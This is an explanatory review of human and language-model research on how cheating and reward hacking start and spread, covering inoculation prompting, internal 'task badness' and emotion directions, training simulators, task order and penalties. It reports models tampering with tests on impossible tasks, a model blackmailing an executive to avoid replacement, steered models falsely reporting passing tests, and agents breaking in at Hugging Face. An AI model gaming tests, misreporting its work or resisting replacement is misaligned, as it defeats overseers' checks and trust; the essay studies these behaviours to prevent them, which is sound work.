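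That can't be the whole benefit, since irrelevant instructions usually work less well. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts. So the instruction's content matters, but apparently because it predicts the behaviour. A member of Wichers's project reached a similar view in the online discussion of the post *Inoculation prompting*. The original theory was that the instruction would make hacking a form of obedience, but the member came to think that it works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a hacking persona.

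Much of the apparent contradiction also comes from when researchers measure the behaviour. A person who has found an excuse can use it again at the next temptation, but with inoculation prompting, researchers remove the permission before they test the model. The permission does encourage misconduct while it is in force. Olmo 7B learned to hack fastest when the prompt asked for hacking, and misconduct can return when researchers put an inoculation prompt back. The closest human equivalent of an inoculated model would be someone who cheated under an instruction and then faced a situation where the instruction no longer applied.

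Researchers could test this by giving people two unrelated tasks and varying the first. One group would have permission to overstate their scores on it, another would be able to overstate them but have no permission, and a third would be unable to overstate them. On the second task, overstating would be clearly against the rules for everyone. If permission prevents spread in people, those who had permission should cheat no more on the second task than those who were unable to overstate on the first. Those who could overstate without permission should cheat more than both. None of the studies of excuses above made this comparison.

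### Does the stated reason cause the act?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A justification in that reasoning may not cause the hack that follows, since the model might have made the same choice anyway. When Golechha and colleagues' models reasoned as if they were solving a problem and then hacked it, their written reasoning can't have fully explained the act.

The Llama experiment raises a similar doubt about whether stated beliefs predict the effects of later training. After training on the documents, the model said that hacking was good and approved of its own hacks, but learning to hack still made it more misaligned. A person can also give a sincere justification that had little to do with their choice. Mulder and van Dijk avoided relying on such reports by assigning the arguments and then measuring what people chose. Even so, they showed only that writing an argument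 can affect a later choice, not that people's own excuses caused their first offence.

Written reasoning can still have an effect when it is in the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained copies of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers that another model had written under an inoculation prompt. Some copies also saw the reasoning behind the answers, which could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. When the researchers repeated the training instruction in the test, 3.1% of these copies' answers were misaligned, compared with 6.3% for copies trained on the same answers without the reasoning. The difference is small, but it suggests that an innocent explanation in the training data can reduce the spread of misconduct. Reasoning can also do harm, as when GPT-4o-mini hacked more after training on honest solutions whose reasoning focused on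 passing the tests.

To test whether a justification causes the hack that follows it, researchers could interrupt a model after it writes the justification, replace that passage with neutral text of similar length, and let the model continue. In other attempts, they should replace a different passage, in case any interruption changes the result. If the model hacks just as often without the justification, the justification probably wasn't the cause. If it hacks less only when the justification is missing, the justification contributed to the hacking.

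## Emotional restraint and the pressure of failure

Emotion can affect cheating in two ways. In Sharot's explanation of the amygdala result, unease holds people back less each time they cheat. But people may also cheat because they are about to miss a goal. A salesperson who is two sales short on the last day of the month might invent two, even if they have rarely cheated before.

These explanations predict different patterns. If discomfort fades with repetition (habituation), people should cheat more readily the more often they have cheated before, and this should carry over to the next task. If pressure is the cause, cheating should depend on how the current task is going. The pressure should ease once the person reaches the goal, even dishonestly, and return when another goal is in danger. Someone who cheats on ten hard tasks in a row fits both explanations. If the eleventh task is easy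 but offers a chance to steal a little extra, only habituation predicts that they will take it more readily than before.

### Unmet goals

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether goals lead people to cheat. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make words out of seven letters. The researchers told 57 of them to do their best and gave 44 the goal of making nine words per round. The other 53 had the same goal and could pay themselves $2 for each round in which they met it. Only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had done well enough to meet this goal.

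After the last round, the students checked their own words with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine. They handed in their workbooks and answer sheets separately, so cheating seemed impossible to trace. But an extra round had given each student a unique set of letters, which secretly linked the two.

| Group | Overstated at least once | Overstated after making exactly eight valid words |
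|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 cases (15%) |
| Goal without pay | 22.7% | 10 of 29 cases (34%) |
| Goal with pay | 30.2% | 16 of 33 cases (48%) |

A goal increased cheating even when no money depended on it, although the evidence is weaker than for the paid goal. The two goal groups did not differ significantly. Some students may have miscounted, but miscounting should produce understatements as well as overstatements, and overstatements were significantly more common in both goal groups.

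Students were most likely to lie when they had narrowly missed the goal. Those who made both honest and false claims averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted missing the goal. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to excuse, which would weaken restraint, and that a narrow miss is more painful to admit, which would increase pressure. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The result also doesn't quite fit the idea that people lie because a goal is slipping out of reach, since students lied least when they were furthest from it.

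The experiment could not test habituation, because students made all seven claims in one sitting after they had finished making words. It also didn't measure emotion, so the researchers inferred the psychological costs and rewards from behavior. A later article, *Motivated to disengage*, argues that the rewards of reaching a goal don't fully explain this kind of cheating, and links the cheating to commitment to the goal and moral disengagement. In the word experiment, however, students who overstated their results had not reported significantly more commitment than the others.

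### A direction built from everyday stories

Language models also tend to cheat on tasks they can't complete, and researchers can look inside a model while this happens. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an internal representation of a task going badly. They had three models write short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup. In some stories the work advanced steadily, while in others fixes failed and old problems came back. The instructions banned emotional language and any statement of how the task was going, and none of the stories involved hacking. The researchers then averaged a model's internal activity over each kind of story and took the difference:

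v_bad = mean activity (going badly) − mean activity (going well).

They also removed patterns common in neutral conversations, so that the direction would not reflect grammar or subject matter. They call a model's activity along this direction "task badness" and express it as a percentage of the overall size of the model's activity.

To check what the direction measured, they told the models in one sentence that a fix had failed for the *N*th time and that the test run had taken *M* seconds. Task badness rose with *N* until about the tenth failure, but didn't rise comparably with *M*. So the direction responds to failure and not just to larger numbers. It may still be partly about software, because many of the stories were about programming, and a published example describes a test failing for the third time.

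### Task badness before and after a hack

The clearest results came from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with contradictory tests. The instructions forbid changing the tests, so an honest model has to report that the task is impossible. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared 48 runs in which Qwen tampered with the tests to 48 in which it didn't. In the ten turns before the tampering, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1%. In the other runs, it rose by 0.2 points over the same stretch.

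No particular level of task badness triggered a hack. In 73% of honest runs, task badness at some point reached the level at which other runs hacked. The rise in task badness within a run was more informative. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run had the larger rise 77% of the time.

Task badness peaked at 6.5% just after the first tampering and had fallen to 0.8% by the last three turns. In runs where the model kept failing without tampering, it was still 5.6% at the end. The researchers describe the hack as relieving a state of pressure. A simpler explanation is that the direction represents how the task is going, and task badness falls because the tests pass once the model has altered them.

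Steering provides better evidence that the representation affects the model's behavior. On one task, Qwen normally cheated in 97% of attempts. When the researchers subtracted the direction at a strength of 0.25 (a quarter the size of the model's activity), the rate fell to 39%. Qwen still pointed out that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. On another task, adding the direction at the same strength raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

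Subtracting more of the direction reduced cheating to 10% at a strength of 0.375 and to zero at 0.5. But at 0.5 the model could no longer read its results properly. In 13 of 20 attempts, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after a failure message. An agent that reasons as if it has passed has no reason to cheat, so a cheating rate of zero overstates its honesty. Ordinary capability tests would mostly miss this problem, and even the solvable version of the same task did not reveal it, because there the model was right to report that it had passed.

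These interventions were also much larger than any change that occurred naturally. The rise before a hack was only about a tenth of the change from steering at 0.25, so that rise probably explains only part of Qwen's ordinary cheating.

The effect was partly specific to task badness. At a strength of 0.25, subtracting a direction for desperation cut cheating to 64%, and subtracting one for an impossible task cut it to 80%. Subtracting a random direction made no difference, but subtracting one for nostalgia, which has no obvious connection with cheating, cut the rate to 83%. The researchers then split the task badness direction into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion concepts and a remainder. At equal strength, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, and subtracting the remainder reduced it to 70%. The stories contained no emotional language, so the model had apparently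 connected failing work with distress on its own.

### Weaker results in Gemma and GPT-OSS

In Google's Gemma-4-31B, task badness was also higher before a hack on ImpossibleBench, but the difference was smaller. Subtracting the direction cut cheating from 42% to 20%, and adding it raised cheating to 56%. The runs ended too soon after the hack to show whether task badness would have fallen.

The result was different on a business task in which a reviewer kept rejecting Gemma's work and Gemma could open a competitor's finished document. Steering had no significant effect on how often Gemma copied the document. The instructions did not clearly forbid copying, and Gemma's reasoning did not show whether it regarded this as cheating. The researchers suggest that task badness drives only hacks that the model represents as forbidden. This is a reasonable guess, but a single task is not enough to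 establish it.

In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. The researchers tested steering on a programming problem where the model could call a forbidden function that returned the answer. Subtracting task badness cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. But steering with one of two random directions cut it further, to 0.7% (1 of 146 attempts), apparently by making the model reason for longer and solve the problem honestly more often. The reduction therefore did not count as specific to task badness under the researchers' preregistered rule. The pressure account has good support in Qwen, moderate support in Gemma and little in GPT-OSS.

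### Desperation, calm and nervousness

The method of building a direction from stories came from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and extracted a direction for each emotion. They then measured activity along the "desperate" direction while the model tried to write a function that added up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Activity rose as attempts failed, stayed high as the model worked out a shortcut that worked only on the test lists, and fell after the shortcut passed the tests.

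On seven impossible programming tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% when researchers steered the model strongly against desperation to about 70% when they steered it strongly towards desperation. Steering towards calm cut hacking from about 65% to 10%. Desperation often did not show in the text, and the model could describe a hack in methodical language even as the researchers steered it towards desperation. When they suppressed calm, the writing became agitated, with outbursts in capital letters.

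These results fit the pressure account, but the finding most relevant to restraint came from a blackmail test. In a simulated company, an early version of the model learned that the executive about to replace it was having an affair. When the researchers weakened the "nervous" direction, the model was more likely to blackmail him, and its reasoning contained fewer moral reservations. So activity that represents nervousness can hold a model back, much as unease may hold back a person. However, the researchers weakened this activity artificially, and they did not show that it weakens when a model misbehaves repeatedly or that it restrains reward hacking.

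Restraint and pressure can both involve unpleasant emotions, so it matters which emotion a researcher changes. In the blackmail test, steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced misconduct. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that positive emotions increased that model's destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. A general negative mood can't explain all these results. Desperation may push a model towards a forbidden act while worry about the act holds it back.

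Recognising that an act is wrong isn't enough to stop it. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, internal measurements suggest that the model registers some reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. A restraint signal would therefore have to make an act less likely as well as mark it as forbidden.

None of this shows that models feel desperate or nervous. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't imply subjective experience. They found that the model uses largely the same emotion representations for itself, its users and fictional characters, probably because it learned them by predicting human writing. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that the evidence doesn't even establish states that function like pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not those states are conscious. The same measurements could reflect preferences, value judgments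 or role-play.

A model trained on many stories about desperate people cutting corners may cheat when its own task resembles those stories. The similarity to human behaviour would then be real, but it would come from imitation, so it wouldn't be independent evidence that failure leads any goal-seeking system to cheat.

### Failure, threats and unclear rules

Steering changes a model's activity directly, so it doesn't show how much the experience of failure matters in ordinary use. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Ozer and Nti varied the situation instead. They drew on criminology, including strain theory, the idea that blocked goals and harsh treatment make people more likely to break rules. Five models worked on 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. For example, one specification called for a program that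 recognises palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". A model counted as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty test.

Ozer and Nti compared three conditions: no added pressure, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. Across 600 attempts, pressure raised the odds of cheating by a factor of 1.76, but this result was not statistically significant after the planned correction for testing several hypotheses. Two Claude models never cheated. Among the three models that did, the cheating rate rose from 68% without added pressure to 86% with repeated failure, but was 67% under the shutdown threat. This comparison was not planned, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the difference suggests. If the difference holds up, it would support a specific link between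 failure and cheating, because a general effect of threatening language should also have appeared under the shutdown threat.

A further experiment limits how much pressure can explain. The researchers added a short instruction to follow the specification over a contradictory test, leave the test failing and report the conflict. The models didn't cheat in any of the 280 attempts, with or without repeated failure. Five of the seven models had previously cheated in 88% of comparable attempts. Pressure may therefore matter mostly when a model has to decide which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Qwen's behaviour on ImpossibleBench suggests that a rule against changing tests isn't always enough to prevent cheating, but that rule doesn't include permission to fail.

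The models' reasoning is further evidence that awareness does little to restrain cheating. In 97% of 467 cheating attempts, the model recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, and in about a third it called its own approach a hack or cheating.

Some apparent effects of pressure may just be responses to wording. In another part of the study, models chose between smaller immediate payments and larger later ones. A sentence about being under pressure made them more impatient, but the effect was 4.5 times as large when the sentence followed an earlier answer in the same conversation. The models probably treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer. *Under Pressure* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its very small Qwen model used the language of shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs with pressuring prompts and in none with calm ones, but it may have been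 echoing the prompt.

### Relief after one hack and habituation over many

Both people and some models cheat more when they have not met a goal, which is the closest match between the human and model results, though a limited one. In models, a representation of failure also rises before some hacks, and changing it changes how often they cheat. Schweitzer and colleagues measured no comparable internal state in people.

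How distance from the goal affects specification gaming is also unclear. The students lied most when they were one word short. A model on an impossible task may also come within one test of passing, but it has usually failed many times by then. Researchers could separate the effects of near misses and repeated failure by varying how many tests a model still fails and how many attempts it has already made. If models resemble the students, they should hack most when they fail only one test, even after few failed attempts.

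The drop in task badness after a hack is a different kind of change from the fading signal in the penny-jar experiment. Habituation would mean that a model's tenth hack produced a weaker response than its first, although the acts were equally serious. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that task badness rises to 6 before the first hack and falls to 1 afterwards. If it rises to 6 again before the tenth hack, on the tenth impossible task, the model has not habituated.

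The two signals also affect cheating in opposite ways. Cheating should become more likely when restraint weakens and less likely when pressure weakens, as it did when researchers subtracted task badness. So even if task badness did fade over many hacks, that alone should reduce cheating.

Pressure can also make cheating appear to spread when it hasn't. A model that fails at two unrelated tasks may cheat on both because both are hard, without the first cheat influencing the second. Similarly, mounting failures in a long run could lead a model from a minor hack to a serious one, even if the minor hack didn't make the serious one easier. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues expect this kind of misconduct late in long runs on tasks an agent keeps failing, and suggest that it may help explain incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents facing very hard tasks.

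Training could still make pressure cause hacking to spread. If a model hacks when task badness is high and earns a reward, reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between task badness and hacking. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* found that training on a simple maze drew on an existing representation of how well the model was doing, which makes this more plausible. A model trained this way should hack more on other tasks it fails, even unrelated ones, but not on tasks it finds easy. None of the steering experiments tested this, because they all used models that had already finished training.

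### Looking for a restraint signal during training

No published study appears to have tracked an internal restraint signal in a model while training repeatedly rewarded the model for hacking. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion representations before and after the later stages of Claude's training and found more activity for "brooding" and "gloomy" afterward and less for "playful". But they did not examine whether repeated hacks changed the model's response to hacking.

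The closest study is *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Before training, Wu and Tang used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to build a direction in the models' activations that represents taking shortcuts. Activity along this direction rose as hacking became more common, and stayed level in copies that couldn't edit the tests. But the direction tracks the hacking itself, so activity along it would probably rise even if nothing that restrained the models was weakening. Hacking also took over sooner when Wu and Tang limited how much the models could learn from honest successes. That resembles pressure from failure, but ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain it, because honest solutions were reinforced less.

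*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related experiment in which researchers would first train a model to respect a rule, then reward it only for completing tasks. They would count how many exposures it takes before the model breaks the rule. This would measure how quickly restraint weakens in the model's behaviour, but not whether an internal signal fades first.

To test for habituation, researchers would first need a direction that restrains hacking. The "nervous" direction and directions for guilt are candidates. Guilt alone may not work, since activity related to guilt and shame rose along with other negative emotions before Qwen's hacks. If a direction does restrain hacking, weakening it should make an untrained model hack more.

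They would then train two identical copies of the model, one with loopholes open and one with them closed. At intervals, they would present both copies with the same recorded hacks as if each copy had just written them, and measure the average restraint signal *r*. At training step *t*, the effect of rewarded hacking on the signal would be

D(t) = r_open(t) − r_closed(t).

Habituation predicts that D becomes increasingly negative, and that it falls before hacking rises further. Using the same recorded hacks each time ensures that the signal doesn't change simply because the model has moved on to different hacks. The researchers would also have to check that the direction still represented the same thing after training, as Wu and Tang did for theirs. Finally, they could restore the signal by steering. If losing the signal had caused the extra hacking, restoring it should reduce the hacking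 while the model still keeps track of which tests it failed.

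## Task order and early intervention in training

Developers can't close every loophole before training starts, but they can choose the order of tasks, the number of attempts at each one, and how to respond to the first hacks. Which of these choices matters most depends on why hacking grows.

If specification gaming escalates in models the way small dishonesty does in people, the first small violations matter most, because each one makes the next easier. The increase in severity from one violation to the next matters too, since a model might be less likely to make one large jump than several small ones. In that case, developers should correct minor hacks at once and avoid ordering tasks so that their loopholes become gradually more serious.

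If training simply reinforces whatever earns reward, a minor hack is dangerous only because it scores well. The risk then depends on how often the model finds a hack and how often it succeeds honestly, because honest successes compete with hacks for reinforcement. Developers should worry most about hard tasks with easy loopholes, even if those loopholes look harmless.

### Finding and reinforcing a hack

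Suppose a model hacks a task in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one hack in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is about 15% for 16 attempts and 47% for 64. Reward can strengthen only the hacks that a model tries, so with more attempts per task, hacking should become common sooner.

The effect of a hack also depends on the other attempts in its group. Suppose a group of 16 attempts includes one hack, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. If the other 15 all fail, the average is about 0.06 and the hack is 0.94 above it. If eight of the others pass honestly, the average is about 0.56 and the hack is 0.44 above it. Many versions of the algorithm also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives 3.9 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. With that division, the same hack is reinforced more than four times as strongly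 on a task that the model can't solve honestly.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

*SimHack*, published in October 2026 by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, tests these factors in real training. The researchers recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs of two small Qwen3 models on programming problems with a loophole. In 305 of the runs, the prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code, so a model could write its own version that accepted anything. In the other 20, a model could memorise the answers to the example tests in the prompt.

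They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. If H(t) is the share of hacks at step *t*, the onset is

t₅₀ = min{t : H(t) ≥ 0.5}.

This is the point when hacking becomes dominant, not when it begins. Its timing varied between runs of the same training recipe, and models that hacked more before training did not always reach it sooner.

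The researchers then built a simulator that predicts the onset without running the training. For each problem, the simulator keeps track of the probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, hack it or do something else. At each step it draws a batch of imaginary attempts, B, from these probabilities and updates them:

S(t + 1) ∝ α(B) ⊙ S(t) + β(B).

S(t) is the table of probabilities, and ⊙ means multiplying two tables entry by entry. The α term strengthens or weakens behaviour in proportion to how common it already is, while the β term can also raise the probability of behaviour that is still rare. The sign ∝ means the simulator rescales the results so each problem's probabilities add up to 1. The working version applies the update to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Both terms depend on the whole batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks on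 other problems more likely.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for the larger one under eight new recipes. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. For one recipe, which used a lower learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because hacking never became dominant there. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is about 13%, still roughly half that of the estimate from real runs.

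The simulator does not model how serious a hack is, or anything resembling guilt or self-image. Its success suggests that amplification is enough to explain how one kind of hack becomes frequent. But the hacks within each run were all similar, so the experiment could not test whether minor hacks gradually lead to more serious ones.

The β term also estimates which problems spread hacking most. In the memorisation runs, the top-ranked problem was to count the ways to colour a grid. One of the model's hacks returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. Such blatant hardcoding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually became dominant. A developer who fixed only the most common early failures could therefore miss the ones that contribute most to later hacking.

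### Easy tasks first

Developers often start training with easy tasks and move on to harder ones. In SimHack, this meant sorting the problems by how often the untrained model solved them. Hacking became dominant earlier under this order than under many of the alternatives.

The researchers suggest that the easy-first order groups the hard problems at the end, where honest successes are too rare to compete with hacks. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a lone hack among failures is reinforced most strongly. The explanation is still post hoc, since they did not vary the rate of honest success separately from the order.

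They also used the simulator to screen other orders, and chose four hand-designed ones to test in real training. They compared these with the easy-first order, a random order, and two orders that put the problems the untrained model hacked most either first or last. On average, training ran 96.6% longer under the four chosen orders before hacking became dominant.

The researchers describe this as training longer without hacking, but a run can contain a lot of hacking before it reaches the 50% mark. The chosen task orders delayed hacking from taking over but did not prevent it. The rate of correct solutions without hacking, measured before the onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% to a little over 52%. The models trained with the chosen orders had also trained for longer by then, which may explain some of the gain.

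Hacking also began earlier with more attempts per problem, as the 1% example predicts. But a training step normally covered 16 problems with 16 attempts each. At a hacking rate of 1%, about 92% of steps would contain at least one hack, so the model would have little trouble finding it. Extra attempts should matter more for rarer hacks. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 2.5% of steps would contain a hack with 16 attempts per problem, compared with about 10% with 64. The onset is also measured in steps, and a step with 64 attempts per problem gives the model four times as much practice as a step with 16.

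None of these orders ranks tasks by how serious the violation is, and a problem's difficulty doesn't determine how dangerous its loophole is. SimHack therefore gives developers a reason to be careful with easy-first training, but it doesn't show whether training on minor hacks before serious ones is worse than the reverse, which no experiment has yet tested.

### Early remedies in Countdown-Code

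Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways of stopping hacking before it became established. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to hack almost every puzzle after imitating o4-mini's answers, a few of which were hacks.

One remedy was to remove those hacks from the examples before the model imitated them. Another was to subtract 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the score of every hack during reinforcement learning. A third was to add a warning to the prompt. The mild version told the model to leave test.py alone and use legitimate arithmetic. The strict version, partly in capitals, prohibited any tricks and said they would invalidate the solution.

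| Remedy | Hacking | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks removed from the examples | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the best result |
| Penalty for each hack | Below 20%, with larger penalties working better | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild warning | Below 20%, and fell faster than with penalties | About 40% |
| Strict warning | Below 20%, and fell faster than with penalties | Fell to zero |

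The strict warning suppressed hacking, but the model also stopped solving puzzles altogether, so the warning would have looked successful to anyone who measured only hacking. The reason is unclear, but the warning may have made the model reluctant to edit the files at all, even though the task required it. Inoculation prompting also suppressed hacking once the researchers removed the instruction, but it reduced honest performance early in training, and performance only partly recovered.

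Removing hacks from the examples requires a reliable way to check every answer once, before training, while a penalty requires a detector that works throughout training. Detection is simple in Countdown-Code because every hack changes either test.py or the numbers in the puzzle, and a program can compare the files with the originals. Hacks are harder to detect in most real tasks. Clean examples also can't stop a model from discovering a hack by itself, as two of the eight models in the study did.

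A small amount of early cheating led to much more of it, but the early hacks were no milder than the later ones. Reward only made the same hack more frequent, as amplification predicts. The success of removing so few examples therefore doesn't support a slippery slope.

### When a penalty works

With a penalty of *p*, a hack scores 1 − *p*, an honest solution scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Training makes the hack less likely only if its score is below the average for its group. When hacks are rare, that average is roughly the share of honest solutions, so the penalty discourages hacking only if

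share of honest solutions > 1 − *p*.

To discourage hacking, a penalty of 0.25 requires the model to solve the puzzle in more than 75% of its attempts, while a penalty of 0.75 requires more than 25%. If the model can't solve the puzzle at all, a single hack earns more reward than the failed attempts at either penalty, so training makes hacking more likely. This probably helps explain why larger penalties worked better. It also suggests that developers should combine penalties with tasks the model has some chance of solving.

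The same arithmetic is a reason to intervene early. If all eight attempts at a puzzle are hacks, they all get the same score, whatever the penalty, so the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. When Khalifa and colleagues let the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers vary at random, it hacked in 85% of attempts. At that rate, all eight attempts would be hacks for about 27% of puzzles, or more if the hacking rate varies between puzzles. A penalty could still work through the remaining puzzles, but more slowly.

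This argument requires only that earlier hacks have crowded out honest attempts, not that they have weakened the model's restraint. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model and introducing the same penalty in each, either at the start of training, once 10% of attempts are hacks, or after the onset. Khalifa and colleagues compared kinds of remedy rather than starting times. Yudelson and Ivanov intervened late, and hacking fell only briefly, but they used warnings instead of a penalty and kept rewarding the hacks.

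Penalties also carry the risk of teaching a model to hide its hacks from the detector instead of giving them up.

### Whether good conduct transfers

A developer could train a model to behave well before any hacks appear and hope that this carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer at Anthropic. They tested models in fictional scenarios where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

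The researchers first finetuned the model on about 10,000 examples of refusing such temptations in very similar scenarios, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set. Learning to advise other people changed how the model itself acted in quite different settings. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

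Training directly on scenarios like the test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misconduct in broader automated audits, whereas the model trained to give advice did better in those audits too. A developer who stops only the hacks that a detector catches may therefore leave the wider problem in place and make it harder to see.

Good conduct also survived some later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller model on documents about Claude's constitution and then used reinforcement learning to make it less harmful. The model kept its advantage over a copy that had not been trained on the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

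However, the later training in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment rewarded good behaviour. Training with loopholes would reward bad behaviour, and they explicitly do not claim that their methods would keep a model from learning to hack from such training. Jose and Stastny's Llama experiment also gives reason for caution because earlier training on documents backfired, although those documents approved of hacking instead of encouraging honesty.

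### Correcting people early

Psychologists have tested some ways to interrupt dishonesty, but few experiments correct a small offence and then measure whether a larger one follows. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh and colleagues found that a "prevention focus", a concern with safety and avoiding bad outcomes, weakened the effect of gradually rising temptation. To induce this focus, they had participants complete words such as "secure" and "vigilance", then describe an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid and how they planned to avoid it.

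The Association for Psychological Science also reports the researchers' advice that managers should deal with minor offences before they escalate. That advice is reasonable, but this experiment did not test it, because the exercise was a reminder before a temptation rather than a response to an earlier lapse.

The same state of mind might encourage more dishonesty after a first offence. In *Repeating the Past*, Zhang, Cornwell and Higgins argue that people with a strong prevention focus want to keep things as they are, so they tend to repeat whatever they did first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ethical Violations* describes one of their five studies. Students took a quiz, received a slightly inflated score and could accept or reject it. They then reported their own results on a word puzzle. Those with the strongest prevention focus were more likely to exaggerate their puzzle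 results if they had accepted the false score. There was no such link among students who were more comfortable with change.

The students chose whether to accept the false score, so lasting differences in honesty could explain part of the link. But if the finding is right, a reminder given before any cheating would help people stay honest, while the same reminder after a first lapse might help them stay dishonest. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to get the reminder before or after their first opportunity to cheat.

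Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, tested a simpler intervention, which was to show people how often they had given each answer. In each of 100 rounds, participants briefly saw dots on both sides of a line and reported which side had more. "Left" paid 5 cents and "right" paid half a cent, whether or not the answer was correct. Some participants eventually stopped judging the dots and chose the better-paid side in every remaining round. Of those who saw a running total of their earnings, 45.0% did this, compared with 10.3% of those who saw how often they had answered "left" and "right".

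People were randomly assigned to see one total or the other, so this is good evidence that the display affected cheating. But the second group also didn't see their earnings, and seeing a growing sum of money may encourage people to cheat. Adding a third group that saw neither total would show which total affected cheating.

In an earlier experiment, Reeck and Ariely interrupted people between two paid rounds of the same task and offered them equal pay for both answers. Of the 15 people who had been cheating continuously, five accepted. Participants who switched to equal pay stopped favouring one side, but they no longer had any reason to lie. Those who kept the unequal pay became about 11 percentage points more biased. A pause without a change in the incentive doesn't seem to have been enough to reduce the bias, but the comparison between the groups is weak evidence because participants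 chose their own pay scheme.

### Punishing lies

Evidence on punishment is also mixed. In the die-roll experiment in *Nudging enforcers*, the threat of punishment removed roughly half of people's exaggeration. Their reports were 0.44 points lower on average under the threat, but still about 0.46 points above the true rolls.

Harsh punishment may also make people better at lying. The University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) describes a study by Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee of three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools. One school routinely beat children for small offences, and the other used scolding and time-outs. An experimenter told the children not to peek at a toy, then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When asked, nearly all the peekers from the harsh school lied, compared with just over half from the other.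 The children from the harsh school were also better at keeping up the lie, for example by deliberately naming the wrong toy.

This resembles the risk that a penalised model will learn to hide its hacks. But the researchers did not assign the children to schools at random, so differences between the families could explain part of the result. Punishment and deception can also each cause the other. A study described by the National University of Singapore found that harsh punishment at age 7 predicted more deception at age 8, which predicted harsher punishment at age 9.

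It is harder still to tell whether punishment has benefits that last after it stops. In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, participants could contribute to a common fund. Those who were punished most early in the experiment tended to contribute less after punishment ended, but many had been contributing little from the start. The review *Punishment* finds a similar weakness in much of the evidence that punishment makes cheats cooperate in later rounds. People may instead be responding to more generous contributions from others.

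### Advice from experiments and advice from analogy

Removing hacks from imitation data has the best support from model experiments, although the direct comparison with other remedies used only one model and one kind of puzzle. That comparison also supports penalising hacks that can be detected reliably, and measuring honest performance alongside hacking. Models rewarded for hacking puzzles can also hack ordinary programming tasks, so developers shouldn't ignore a loophole just because the task is unimportant.

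SimHack supports comparing task orders before a long training run and being wary of leaving all the hard tasks until last, though its evidence comes from small models and two loopholes. The advice to introduce penalties early follows from how the algorithm compares attempts, but no one can say how much difference a delay makes until the timing experiment is run.

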